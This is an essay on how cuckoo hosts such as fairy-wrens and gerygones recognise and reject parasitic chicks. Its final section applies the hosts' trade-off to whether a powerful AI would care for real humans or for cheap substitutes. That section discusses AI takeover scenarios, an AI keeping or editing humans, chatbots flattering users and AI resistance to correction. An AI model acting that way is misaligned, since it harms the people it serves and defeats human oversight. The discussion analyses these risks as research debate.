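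The team also measured heart rates in superb fairy-wren eggs, since an embryo's heart slows when it attends to a sound. In 2014 they played recordings of eight females made two years earlier. The embryos' hearts slowed more after five repetitions of the type of element that chicks copy than after five of another type. In 2022, 16 embryos heard six mixtures of the two types, and the proportion had no statistically significant effect on heart rate. The six included the same extremes as in 2014, five of one type or five of the other, so the difference in response may be smaller than the first result suggested. The egg-swapping experiment is much better evidence that superb fairy-wrens learn the call.

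The call may have benefits unrelated to cuckoos. Red-backed fairy-wren chicks that match their mother's call more closely receive more food, and superb fairy-wren embryos that are better at telling calls apart have larger vocal repertoires later. *Prenatal exposure to incubation calls affects song learning in the zebra finch* describes how calls heard in the egg affect development and later behaviour in another Australian songbird. The call could have evolved for any of these reasons and become useful for detecting cuckoos afterwards.

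On the other hand, *Females that experience threat are better teachers* (2014) found that female superb fairy-wrens called more to their eggs after researchers broadcast the song of a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo near the nest. Chicks whose mothers called more also matched the call more closely. This is good evidence that the call now serves partly as a defence against cuckoos, whatever its original function.

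This defence may be risky, because predators can hear the calls. Kleindorfer, Hoi and colleagues (2014), in *The cost of teaching embryos in superb fairy-wrens*, put a quail egg in each of 100 artificial nests and broadcast calls from some of them for five hours a day over three days.

| Calls per hour | Artificial nests | Nests lost to predators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| 15 | 20 | 8 (40%) |
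| 30 | 30 | 20 (67%) |

At real nests, females called an average of 18.3 times an hour where predators later took the eggs and 11.4 times an hour where the eggs survived. The artificial nests probably exaggerate the danger, because a loudspeaker keeps playing when a predator comes near. Predators took the eggs from only 9 of the 42 real nests during incubation, so calling at normal rates can hardly have raised losses by the 32 percentage points that the first two rows of the table imply.

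Even a much smaller increase in predation would be hard to explain if calling only helped parents reject cuckoos. If cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests, parents abandon 40% of the cuckoos and each abandonment recovers half a brood, calling gains parents 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4% of a brood per nest. The gain is smaller if parents would have abandoned some of those cuckoos anyway because they were alone in the nest. If pairs that lose their eggs to a predator also recover half a brood, an increase in predation of 8 percentage points cancels the 4% gain. Normal calling must therefore either raise predation by less than that or have other benefits, such as better-fed chicks.

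### The splendid fairy-wren and the long season

The splendid fairy-wren (*Malurus splendens*) is a close relative that also raises Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos. Lesley and Michael Brooker studied it in Western Australia for 17 years and concluded in 1996 that it accepts cuckoo eggs and chicks. They thought neither evolutionary lag nor the usual disadvantages of rejection explained this, and proposed that the bird's way of life makes acceptance an equilibrium however small those disadvantages are.

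Splendid fairy-wrens keep the same territory for years and can raise several broods in a long season, so a pair that loses its first brood to a cuckoo can nest again. The Brookers argued that a pair is less likely to nest again if it has already raised some young. A pair that rejects the cuckoo may stop after a small brood, while one that accepts it nests again and raises a full brood, so accepters may end up raising as many young as rejecters.

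The cuckoo removes a host egg when it lays, so a pair that ejects the cuckoo's egg raises only two young from that nest, while an unparasitised pair raises three. In *Acceptance by the splendid fairy-wren of parasitism by Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo* (1998), Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem modelled pairs that stop breeding once they have more than a certain number of young. They assumed that pairs that accept the cuckoo's egg have time to replace any parasitised brood.

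| Pairs stop when they have | Accepters | Ejecters, first brood parasitised | Ejecters, two broods parasitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three young | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| More than two young | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In the first row, accepters raise three young, nest again and raise three more. Ejecters also have two successful broods, but each parasitised brood is one egg short. In the second row, accepters stop after their first successful brood, while ejecters have only two young at that point and continue. Acceptance is better only if the limit is three or six and predators always take whole broods. Limits of two, four, five or seven favour ejection.

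The Brookers also overlooked desertion. A female that abandons a parasitised nest and starts again can raise as many young as an accepter, because neither raises any from the first nest. She also saves the time and food that the accepter spends on the cuckoo. If desertion has no drawbacks of its own, it should spread through a population of accepters.

The Brookers had acknowledged that pairs in poor territories lack the time to make up for raising a cuckoo, but expected the successful accepters elsewhere to prevail. Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem replied that some offspring of successful pairs end up in poor territories. If rejection helps those offspring and does no harm in good territories, parents that pass on the tendency to reject should leave more descendants.

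In their reply, *Why do splendid fairy-wrens always accept cuckoo eggs?*, Brooker and Brooker (1998) conceded that acceptance cannot be better than rejection unless rejection has some disadvantage. A long breeding season still matters because it reduces what a pair loses by raising a cuckoo, so even a small rate of recognition error could make acceptance the better choice.

A long season also makes evolutionary lag more plausible, because rejection spreads slowly when it barely benefits the host. Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem therefore concluded that the data on splendid fairy-wrens could not distinguish between lag and equilibrium.

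The superb fairy-wren makes the long-season explanation less convincing. Like the splendid fairy-wren, it is long-lived, stays in its territory, lays up to three clutches a year and has the same main parasite, yet it rejects many cuckoo chicks. Splendid fairy-wrens also attack adult cuckoos, so parasitism seems to harm them enough to make some defence worthwhile. The two species must differ in something other than season length, such as the parasitism rate, the harm done by mistaken rejections or the genetic variation available to selection.

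The difference is probably not the call itself, because Kleindorfer and her co-authors found in 2024 that splendid fairy-wren mothers call to their eggs and that their chicks beg with a similar sound. They did not test whether the parents stop feeding when they hear a foreign call, as superb fairy-wrens do. If the parents do stop, the species already has most of what it needs to reject a cuckoo, and either lag or the risk of abandoning their own chicks could explain why they go no further. If they keep feeding, their chicks' calls probably serve some purpose other than exposing cuckoos.

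## Gerygones: parents that throw cuckoo chicks out

Gerygones are small insect-eating songbirds of Australia and nearby islands. In at least three species, the parents pick up the living cuckoo chick, often within a day of its hatching, and drop it outside the nest. If they do this before the cuckoo has evicted their own eggs or young, they save the brood. Superb fairy-wrens, by contrast, usually abandon a cuckoo chick too late to save their own brood.

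### Five ejections on film

*Evicting cuckoo nestlings from the nest* (Sato, Tokue and colleagues, 2010) reported the first case of parents throwing out cuckoo chicks. The team studied large-billed gerygones in the mangroves of Darwin, in northern Australia, where the little bronze-cuckoo parasitises roughly 40% of nests. *The co-evolution of bronze-cuckoos (Chalcites spp.) and their hosts* (Sato, 2013) reports that the team filmed 22 nests for 523 hours, and that half of the nests were parasitised. At five nests, an adult dragged out a struggling cuckoo chick and dropped it.

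| Nest | What the adult threw out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitised | Cuckoo chick | A predator took the rest |
| Parasitised | Cuckoo chick | A predator took the rest |
| Parasitised | Gerygone chick | A cuckoo fledged |
| Parasitised | Cuckoo chick, gerygone chick and gerygone egg | Nothing was left |
| Unparasitised | Gerygone chick | Two gerygones fledged |

Three of the six chicks were therefore gerygones. Two of the five adults wore coloured rings that identified them as the nest's owners, so at least some of the cases were mistakes by parents rather than attacks by intruders. Sato concedes that the films do not show any parent rescuing its young.

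The mistakes did less harm than one might expect from their number, because a gerygone chick that shares a nest with a cuckoo will die anyway if the cuckoo stays. The clearest loss was the chick thrown out of an unparasitised nest, which comes to 1/11 = 0.09 young per unparasitised nest. In two cases the parents threw out only the cuckoo. If each of these ejections would have saved two young in the absence of predators, the gain is 4/11 = 0.36 young per parasitised nest, and the break-even parasitism rate is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36), or 20%. That is about half the actual rate, so even these error-prone parents probably did better to eject. The figures are very rough, because they come from so few nests and the cameras ran for only about seven hours a day. At two other parasitised nests, the cuckoo's egg or chick disappeared off camera and young gerygones fledged.

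Later in 2010, Kihoko Tokue and Keisuke Ueda described the same behaviour in the mangrove gerygone, another host of the little bronze-cuckoo. These parents ejected the cuckoo almost as soon as it hatched and saved their own brood. Grim notes that they made no mistakes, but that the sample was small. With only a handful of nests, the true error rate could still be 10% or 20%, so the two studies do not necessarily disagree.

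Grim also wanted evidence that the ejected chicks were not simply ill, since many birds remove sick or dead young. Later work makes illness an unlikely explanation, at least in a third species, the fan-tailed gerygone. When four of its chicks died in the nest, their parents removed none of the bodies.

### Do parents recognise the chick itself?

The Czech reed warblers that abandon cuckoo chicks seem to respond to how long they have been feeding the chick, not to what it looks like. Gerygones cannot use that rule, because they throw the chick out on the first day. They also cannot reliably pick out the odd chick. As Sato points out, their clutches usually hold two or three eggs and the cuckoo removes one when she lays, so a cuckoo chick may share the nest with just one gerygone chick.

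A parent could instead compare each chick with a template, an internal standard of what its own young are like. Noh, Gloag and Langmore, in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks* (2018), tested this in large-billed gerygones in Queensland. When they trimmed hatchlings' down feathers, parents rejected cuckoos and sometimes their own young, which is direct evidence that parents respond to a feature of the chick. But parents rejected trimmed cuckoos far more often than trimmed gerygones, so down cannot be the only cue.

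The parents at this site rejected 69% of cuckoo chicks overall. The rate was lower in 2017, when they rejected 13 of 32 cuckoos that were alone in the nest and 2 of 8 that had gerygone chicks beside them (Noh, Gloag and colleagues, *Imperfect mimicry of host begging calls by a brood parasitic cuckoo*, 2021). The difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, but the 13 rejections of lone cuckoos show that a parent does not need one of its own chicks present for comparison.

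Gerygones may also use begging calls to tell cuckoo chicks from their own. On hatching day, cuckoos' calls were shorter than gerygone chicks' but otherwise similar. The calls of cuckoos that the parents accepted were intermediate in length between those of rejected cuckoos and gerygone chicks. However, there were recordings of only four accepted and three rejected cuckoos of that age, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

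Noh and her co-authors argue that the template must be largely innate, because a parent that learned it from its first brood could misimprint on a cuckoo. This is an inference from Lotem's model. Nobody has tested first-time parents while controlling their earlier experience, which Grim thinks is necessary to answer the question. Sato suggested that gerygones might learn safely because cuckoo and gerygone chicks sometimes share the nest for a while, but most of the cuckoos in the 2017 counts were alone.

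Experience has some effect even if the template is innate. Noh and her colleagues found that seeing an adult cuckoo at the nest during laying affected whether parents later rejected the chick. Superb fairy-wrens also reject chicks more readily when cuckoos are around, so hosts can have a largely innate template and still adjust how readily they reject chicks.

### The fan-tailed gerygones of New Caledonia

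The most thorough fieldwork comes from New Caledonia, an archipelago east of Australia, where the shining bronze-cuckoo has a single host, the fan-tailed gerygone. In 2015 Sato and colleagues reported that the host's chicks are either pinkish grey or much darker. Both colours can occur in one brood, so a parent that throws out any odd-looking chick would sometimes throw out its own.

The parents do not seem to make that mistake. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* describes 190 nests, 30 of which contained a cuckoo egg. Fifteen cuckoos hatched, four of them after some time in an incubator, and the parents ejected all 15 within 24 hours. The researchers never saw a parent eject one of its own young.

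Parents made no observed mistakes in 87 broods of known colour, so the true error rate is probably below about 3.4% of broods, provided that no parent threw out a chick before anyone had seen it. The average clutch is two eggs and the cuckoo takes one, so ejection saves about one young. If parents eject 88% of cuckoos, and 3.4% of unparasitised pairs lose one chick by mistake, ejection saves more young than it loses when the parasitism rate is above 0.034/(0.034 + 0.88), or 3.7%. The actual rate was 16%. The evidence is much weaker for broods containing both colours, because there were only eight and even an error rate of 30% could have gone unnoticed.

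The figure of 88% comes from a longer series that partly overlaps the first. In *Discrimination and ejection of eggs and nestlings by the fan-tailed gerygone* (2021), Attisano, Sato and colleagues report that parents ejected 29 of 33 cuckoo hatchlings over eight breeding seasons. The other four evicted the gerygones' eggs. The defence sometimes fails at other sites too, where the researchers saw parents feeding well-grown cuckoos.

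Mistakes became common once the researchers changed the cues. When they placed 14 gerygone hatchlings in the nests of unrelated pairs, the foster parents ejected six. Parents were more likely to eject a hatchling if the researchers had trimmed its down or if it appeared before the pair's own eggs had hatched. Both cues usually indicate a cuckoo, which has sparser down and hatches first. Fan-tailed gerygones may therefore normally make few mistakes partly because their own young rarely hatch early or with sparse down, rather than because they know in detail what a gerygone chick looks like.

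Skin colour mattered much less. Parents threw out 7 of 30 silicone model chicks, and whether a model matched their brood made no detectable difference. At eight nests that also held a cuckoo egg, they kept seven of the models but ejected all six cuckoos that hatched. The models were still and silent, while a cuckoo hatchling moves constantly, so movement may be another cue. The begging calls of real chicks also differed enough in the first three days for a statistical test to identify the species in 91% of 22 cases.

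### Why keep the egg?

A parent that can recognise a cuckoo chick on its first day would do even better to remove the cuckoo's egg. The shining bronze-cuckoo's egg is dark olive brown and the fan-tailed gerygone's is whitish with brown speckles, but more than 16,000 hours of film taken during laying and incubation show no gerygone removing either kind.

Gerygones might leave a cuckoo egg in the nest because it is hard to see in the dark, domed interior or because it is too big to lift. Attisano and colleagues tested both explanations by putting clay eggs of different colours and sizes into nests.

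| Clay egg | Size | Ejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 10 × 7 mm | 73% |
| Coloured like a cuckoo egg | 10 × 7 mm | 53% |
| Coloured like a gerygone egg | 10 × 7 mm | 43% |
| White or dark brown | 15 × 11 mm or 22 × 14 mm | 0% |

The gerygones removed many of the eggs that were half the normal size, including the dark ones, so darkness does not always hide an egg. They kept all the larger ones. A gerygone's bill is less than 13 mm long and about 4 mm wide, and a real cuckoo egg measures about 22.5 by 14.8 mm, so the bird probably cannot grip the egg, but a newly hatched cuckoo is easier to seize.

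Attisano (2026), summarising the New Caledonian work, concludes that gerygones recognise the cuckoo's egg but cannot remove it. The experiment does not establish that they recognise it. The birds ejected small eggs coloured like their own at a rate that did not differ significantly from the others, so they may have responded to size alone. The larger eggs had no bill marks, so the gerygones apparently never tried to remove them, whereas Lindholm's reed warblers pecked at model eggs that they could not remove. Perhaps gerygones never evolved the ability to recognise the cuckoo's egg because their ancestors could not lift it. Bill size may also have prevented some cowbird hosts from evolving egg recognition.

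Deserting the nest is the other way to reject an egg. This host would lose a lot by doing so, because each egg takes more than 20% of the female's weight to produce and a full breeding attempt lasts about half the season.

Sato, Mikami and Ueda (2010) proposed that gerygones may benefit from keeping the cuckoo's egg, through what they call the egg dilution effect. If a nest holds one gerygone egg and one cuckoo egg, and a second cuckoo removes an egg at random, the gerygone egg has an even chance of surviving. If the parents had already ejected the first cuckoo's egg, the second cuckoo would be certain to take theirs. The parents may therefore do best to keep the cuckoo egg and eject the chick when it hatches.

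The dilution idea depends on two cuckoos often using the same nest, but in New Caledonia this was recorded in only one of 68 parasitised nests. Dilution would save half an egg in about 1.5% of parasitised nests, while waiting for the cuckoo to hatch gives it a chance to evict the brood, as 4 of the 33 hatchlings did. Fan-tailed gerygones would do better to remove the egg if they could lift it. Dilution could matter more around Darwin, where parasitism is heavier.

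### How one defence removes the need for another

Whatever the reason, hosts that keep the cuckoo egg meet many more cuckoo chicks than hosts that reject it, so Grim's 2006 argument about weak selection does not apply to them. Grim calls the chick a "rarer enemy" of hosts that reject eggs, extending Richard Dawkins's point that selection for a defence with drawbacks is weak when the enemy is rare. Robert Planqué, Nicholas Britton and colleagues reached a similar result with "strategy-blocking" models, in which a defence that would be worthwhile by itself fails to spread because a better one is already in place.

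Suppose 100 host pairs have cuckoo eggs in 20 of their nests. Egg rejection removes 90% of the cuckoo eggs and saves three host young each time. Chick ejection removes every cuckoo that hatches but saves only two host young each time, because some cuckoos have already begun evicting them. With each defence, hosts also lose an average of 0.1 young by mistake in every nest where there is no cuckoo to remove.

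| Defence | Young saved | Young lost by mistake | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg rejection only | 54 | 8 | +46 |
| Chick ejection only | 40 | 8 | +32 |
| Both | 58 | 18 | +40 |

Chick ejection is clearly better than no defence. But if the hosts already reject eggs, only two cuckoos hatch. Ejecting them saves four young, while mistakes in the other 98 nests lose nearly ten, so selection would remove chick ejection. If chick ejection had evolved first, egg rejection could still spread, because the net gain would rise from 32 to 40, and chick ejection would then disappear.

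The result reverses when cuckoo eggs match the host's better. If hosts catch only 30% of them, egg rejection alone gains 10 young, both defences together gain 29, and chick ejection alone still gains 32. The result also reverses when the egg is too dark to see or, as seems to be the case for fan-tailed gerygones, too big to lift. Fan-tailed gerygones also fail to keep adult cuckoos away. According to Attisano, they attack a model cuckoo near the nest, but cuckoos parasitise pairs that attack the model as often as pairs that do not.

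The strategy-blocking models predict that a host should not have both defences, while Grim allows imperfect forms of the two to coexist. In the example, the answer depends on the error rate. If mistakes with chicks fall from 0.1 to 0.01 young per nest, a host with both defences gains 49 young, more than with egg rejection alone. Evidence from fan-tailed gerygones cannot distinguish between the two arguments, because these birds reject no natural eggs and should therefore reject chicks under either one.

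Some hosts that accept cuckoo eggs also accept the chicks. The grey gerygone of New Zealand, another host of the shining bronze-cuckoo, accepts both. It may lack the genetic variation needed to evolve rejection, or its cuckoo may have become too good a mimic.

### Cuckoo chicks that resemble the host's

When hosts throw out cuckoo chicks, cuckoos would be expected to evolve chicks that look like the hosts' own. Many bronze-cuckoo chicks do, although they do not grow up beside host chicks. *Visual mimicry of host nestlings by cuckoos* (2011) compared the chicks of three bronze-cuckoo species with their hosts' chicks as a bird would see them. Each species' chicks looked more like those of its own hosts than those of other hosts, and how closely they matched varied with the diversity of its hosts.

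Noh and colleagues found that the little bronze-cuckoo's begging call was most like the large-billed gerygone's on hatching day, when most rejection occurs, and that the two became easy to tell apart within a week. When the researchers moved cuckoos to the nests of lovely fairy-wrens, which this species does not use, the cuckoos kept the same calls. The resemblance is therefore probably inherited, whereas Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo can adjust its call after hatching.

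In New Caledonia, gerygone chicks come in two colours, and their skin colours differ more from each other than either does from that of the usual, pale cuckoo chick. A chick of intermediate colour might pass as the hosts' own in any brood. But the parents in the experiments took little notice of skin colour, so how parents reject chicks today does not obviously explain this match. The colours may be left over from an earlier stage of the arms race, when parents did rely on them.

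Chick mimicry can also help to split a cuckoo species. A chick cannot resemble the young of two hosts that look very different, so where both hosts reject chicks unlike their own, cuckoos that specialise on one host should leave more offspring. A chick's appearance depends on genes from both parents, so if a female adapted to one host mates with a male adapted to the other, their young may match neither. Common cuckoos largely avoid this problem with blue eggs, because females inherit that colour from their mothers. Rejection of chicks should therefore separate cuckoo populations more strongly than rejection of eggs.

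Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported evidence of this process in 2024. They found that bronze-cuckoos using different hosts had diverged genetically and in appearance, even where they lived in the same area. Across cuckoos, the lineages that harm their hosts most had formed new species faster. The genetic differences between neighbouring bronze-cuckoos are the stronger evidence, since geographic separation cannot explain them. Australian National University's *Coevolution a driving force behind biodiversity on Earth* presents the study as an explanation for why millions of species exist, a claim that goes far beyond cuckoos.

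Attisano compared shining bronze-cuckoos from Australia, New Caledonia and New Zealand. In each region, the chicks look and sound like those of the local hosts. Selection by hosts could explain this, but wide stretches of sea separate the populations, which would probably have diverged in some respects anyway.

Resemblance alone is not evidence that hosts reject chicks. In Attisano's comparison, the match is closest where nobody has seen hosts reject the cuckoo. Perhaps the mimics there have defeated an earlier defence, but the same pattern would appear if rejection had not caused the resemblance. A parasite might resemble the host's young because parents then feed it more, or because quiet calls protect both from the same predators. *Cheating birds mimic host nestlings to deceive foster parents*, from the University of Cambridge, describes parasitic finches whose imperfect mimicry of host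 chicks may be an exaggeration that brings them extra food.

*Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that young cuckoos raised by brown babblers sound like their hosts, but those raised by blackcap babblers do not. The two babblers live and breed in similar ways, so shared surroundings seem a poor explanation for the similarity. However, no one has documented either host rejecting a cuckoo chick, and the researchers do not claim to have established mimicry. Experiments that alter the chick, as Noh and her co-authors did by trimming its down feathers, are much better evidence of what parents reject than vocal similarity is.

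### Chick rejection in the rest of the world

Attisano says that direct evidence of defences against parasitic nestlings comes only from Oceania, and that hosts elsewhere either accept the chick or reject it around the time it leaves the nest. The Czech reed warblers and the baywings of South America reject the chick at that later stage. María De Mársico and colleagues reported in 2012 that baywings raise young screaming cowbirds, which look like their own fledglings, but that once young shiny cowbirds, which look different, have left the nest, baywings stop caring for them.

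No one seems to have reported parents throwing out live cuckoo chicks anywhere outside Australasia, but ejection would be easy to miss because it can happen within hours of hatching. A researcher who visits every day or two would find only that the cuckoo had gone, and could conclude that a predator had taken it or that the egg had failed. Filming nests on the day the cuckoo hatches would show whether a given host ejects chicks.

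If European hosts really do not eject cuckoo chicks, the low error rate in New Caledonia makes one equilibrium explanation less convincing, namely that hosts accept the chicks because they would make too many mistakes in recognising them. Gerygones there can recognise a cuckoo hatchling in a dim nest on its first day, even when it resembles their own chicks. The common cuckoo's chick looks much less like its hosts' chicks. Reed warbler chicks hatch as naked as the cuckoo, so their parents could not use down to tell them apart, but dunnock chicks hatch with conspicuous dark down, so it is hard to argue that dunnocks could not tell the difference.

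The rarer-enemy argument still allows acceptance of the chick to be an equilibrium in hosts that reject most cuckoo eggs. Recognition may also have drawbacks other than mistakes. In *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, Sheehan and Reeve (2020) treat the ability to recognise others as an investment, which may not be worthwhile if the skill is rarely used.

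Neither argument does much to explain why the dunnock, which also accepts cuckoo eggs, accepts the chicks. If ejecting a cuckoo chick saved three young and dunnocks matched the fan-tailed gerygones' success, ejection would be beneficial on average once more than about 1% of nests were parasitised, even with mistakes in 3.4% of unparasitised nests. The rate assumed earlier for dunnocks was 5%, so evolutionary lag is the natural explanation for why they don't eject the chicks.

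But the first dunnocks to eject chicks might do it as badly as the gerygones filmed at Darwin. With those success and error rates, and still three young to save, the break-even parasitism rate is about 14%. At 5% parasitism, selection would then remove the habit before it could improve. The Darwin figures are too few to be strong evidence, but they show how a host could remain at a local optimum, accepting every cuckoo chick, even though a well-developed defence would leave it with more young.

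## Would an AI reject cheap substitutes for humans?

A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because the chick supplies the cues that trigger the warbler's care. An AI's care for humans might be exploited in the same way. Suppose training leaves a very powerful AI with some care for humans, perhaps as one preference among many. Simulated people, humans edited to be easier to please, and artificial conversation partners could all satisfy that preference, and some of them would need far less land, food and energy than existing people.

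AI researchers have debated this question without drawing on research about birds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, think an AI would very probably not care about existing people in a way that helped them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, thinks it could well care about them a little.

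### Why people are rarely the cheapest option

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods would cause human extinction. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an essay from the book's online supplement, they respond to the hope that an AI would spare humans because humans supply something it values. Their example is an AI that likes symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical and make many symmetrical things like wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical objects. Even if its notion of symmetry ranked humans very highly, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive or engineer more symmetrical people, and keep them in farms to save space.

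People have treated livestock in much this way. Farmers bred chickens that lay faster and housed them in whatever conditions gave the most eggs for the money, and some modern chickens have such large breasts that they cannot walk. Several companies now hope to make beef without cows. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about the chickens, not from demand for cheap eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to a plan by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to build an AI that values truth and curiosity. They argue that free and happy humans would not be the most efficient source of whatever kind of truth it looked for.

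This is a strong argument about preferences that have nothing to do with human welfare. It does not settle what happens if an AI does care about humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such an AI could in theory treat people well. They worry that training will instead produce a preference for something close to human welfare that can be satisfied without humans. The book's example is Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to delight its users. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and keeps humans in captivity, where they express delight all day. In a version with one small complication, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners and has no further use for humans.

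*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement, explains why training might go wrong in this way. Squirrels hoard nuts without understanding winter, because natural selection could produce an urge to hoard more easily than a plan for surviving until spring. Training an AI likewise strengthens whatever produces good results on the developers' measures. The data from conversations with users fit two aims equally well, helping a person and getting the person to say it helped. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots have largely learned the second aim, and cite their habit of flattering users, even those who are losing touch with reality.

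An artificial user who is always pleased would fully satisfy the second aim without serving the first at all. But flattery is only modest evidence for the Mink story. It shows that training on approval can produce a drive that doesn't always serve people's good, but not that a chatbot with this drive would prefer an artificial user's approval. Nobody knows whether a much more capable system would keep the drive in that form.

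### A little care for people who already exist

In a public exchange with Soares in 2023, Christiano argued that an AI might well be slightly kind, meaning that it would care whether the weak creatures that actually exist get what they want. He distinguished this from liking the look of cows, a preference that some highly optimised cow-shaped object could satisfy better than a cow. A person who is kind to a cow wants that particular cow to have what it wants, so replacing the cow would not satisfy them.

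Christiano's main evidence was that humans have some of this kindness. They are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thought they would devote well over a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. A superintelligent AI could give existing humans a good life with a far smaller share of its resources. He therefore thought it overconfident to say that an AI would almost certainly devote less than a trillionth to them. He added that tiny amounts of kindness take so few resources that selection would hardly act against them, and that developers train AIs to imitate humans and to appear kind. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

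Soares doubted that humans are kind in the required sense. He thought people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted. He also pointed out that an AI might not spend even a trillionth of its resources on existing people, because it could find something very similar that it liked better and spend the trillionth on that.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They argue that an AI's preferences would interact, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them. Humans who love nature might still edit out parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI might similarly keep a version of humanity edited to its own taste, or copy people's brains into a computer to save physical matter. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise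 for nematodes, the most numerous of them. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, they suggest that even an AI devoted to its actual creators, rather than to a substitute, might do humanity little good. It might stop them from reproducing, keep the last generation in modest comfort and take the rest of the universe for itself.

Christiano replied that this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. If someone trying to help a creature finds that it hates the proposed help, they usually try something else. Respecting another's wishes often means leaving them alone, and it does not require a complete theory of what they would want on reflection. In response, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

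Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the objection closest to the cuckoo problem. He expected that an AI with some concern for humans would, after enough reflection, direct that concern at an idealised human whom present-day people only loosely resemble. He speculated that a language model's ideal might be something better than any person at producing internet text. Biologists would call such an ideal a supernormal stimulus. Christiano did not believe that reflection would remove nearly all of a person's concern for people who already exist, and he saw no strong reason to assume that it would do so for an AI.

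Human behaviour supports both sides. People protect endangered species at some expense, but they spend far more on farming animals than on giving animals what they want. Christiano's point about weak selection is less reassuring than it seems, because if training does little to remove a trace of kindness, it may do equally little to direct that kindness towards existing people.

### The host's trade-off applied to an AI

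Cuckoo hosts don't appear in any of these arguments. Applying the hosts' arithmetic to an AI is an analogy, and its numbers are invented to show how the parts of the calculation relate to each other.

Suppose that a share *p* of the candidates for an AI's care are substitutes and the rest are real humans. If the AI screens them, it catches a share *h* of the substitutes and wrongly rejects a share *a* of the humans. Let *b* be what it loses by accepting one substitute, and *c* what it loses by rejecting one human. Screening pays when

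*phb* > (1 − *p*)*ac*.

This is the same comparison that gave the reed warblers' break-even parasitism rate. If an AI screens 1,000 candidates, half of them substitutes, and catches 90% of the substitutes but mistakenly rejects 5% of the humans, it keeps out 450 substitutes and turns away 25 humans. Screening is then worthwhile if *b* is more than 25/450 of *c*, or *c*/18. If *b* is smaller, substitutes have to make up more than half of the candidates before screening is worthwhile.

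| Loss from accepting one substitute | Screening pays if substitutes exceed |
|---|---|
| Equal to *c* | 5% of candidates |
| *c*/10 | 36% |
| *c*/18 | 50% |
| *c*/100 | 85% |
| Zero | Never |

The last row matters most. If the AI loses nothing by accepting a substitute, screening isn't worthwhile, however accurate it is. Checking also takes some effort, so even an AI that never made a mistake would not screen if *b* were close enough to zero.

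On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, *b* would often be negative. If a simulated person satisfied an AI as well as a real one and used a thousandth of the resources, the AI could have a thousand simulated people for each human it gave up. It would then have a reason to replace humans, and any screening it did would be to find the real people. The AI could also make the substitutes itself, as Mink would make its own conversation partners, whereas a cuckoo has to get its egg into the warbler's nest.

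Other people or AIs might also supply substitutes. If a powerful AI gave every human an allowance, anyone able to fake a human could profit by doing so, which is much closer to what cuckoos do. But the AI would have a motive to detect the fraud only if it cared whether the money reached an existing person.

Some simulated people might deserve care in their own right, in which case accepting them would not simply be a mistake. But existing humans would not benefit if the AI used its whole budget on simulations.

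### What would make acceptance a loss

Natural selection acts against a host that raises a cuckoo, whatever the host wants. A warbler content to feed the chick would still leave no young from that nest, and if warblers that rejected cuckoos left more young, the tendency to accept them would become rarer in the next generation. Reproduction therefore determines *b* for a bird. For an AI, *b* is determined only if somebody or something penalises the AI for accepting substitutes, or if the AI has a value of its own that a substitute fails to satisfy.

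Further training could supply the penalty if developers showed an AI substitutes and marked it down whenever it treated one as a person. Developers have an advantage over nature because they can choose how often substitutes appear. If they left this to chance and only one training case in 1,000 contained a substitute, screening with the error rates above would be worthwhile only if *b* were about 55 times *c*. Ordinary training would then teach the AI to accept everyone, much as selection for recognising cuckoo chicks is weak in hosts that rarely meet one. More fundamentally, graders can penalise only the substitutions they notice. If a fake user gives the same approval as a real one and the score depends on approval, training doesn't penalise the AI for preferring the fake.

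Competition between AIs would also be a form of selection, but it would favour the wrong systems, those that use their resources to gain more. Looking after real humans would leave such a system with fewer resources for growth, and it would lose less by looking after simulated ones that need little.

Humans could correct the AI instead, by complaining, retraining it or switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's willingness to let people fix their mistakes matters much more in practice than getting its values exactly right at the start. They also think this willingness would be hard to maintain as the AI became more capable. Correction would also fail if the AI edited people until they were content with what it had done, because nobody would then complain.

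The remaining possibility is that the AI cares about existing people in particular, which is what Christiano means by kindness. Such an AI would count substituting a simulated stranger as a failure to help the person it was meant to help, so *b* would be positive without any outside penalty. It would also have a reason to avoid changes to itself that would weaken this value. Most parents would refuse to exchange their child for a healthier and better-behaved copy, so minds can care in this way. But some of that attachment probably comes from the same kind of selection that acts on warblers. An AI would have to get it another way, such as by imitating people who have it.

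Edited humans would be the hardest case, even for an AI with the right sort of value, because they begin as existing people and each small change might look like help. The AI would have to care whether people agreed to the changes in advance, not just whether they were pleased afterwards.

### Pressure, mistakes and simulated users

If the analogy holds, correction takes time and has to continue. Rejection of cuckoo eggs can take hundreds of generations to spread where parasitism is light, and it can fade when cuckoos decline, as it did among the reed warblers on Wicken Fen.

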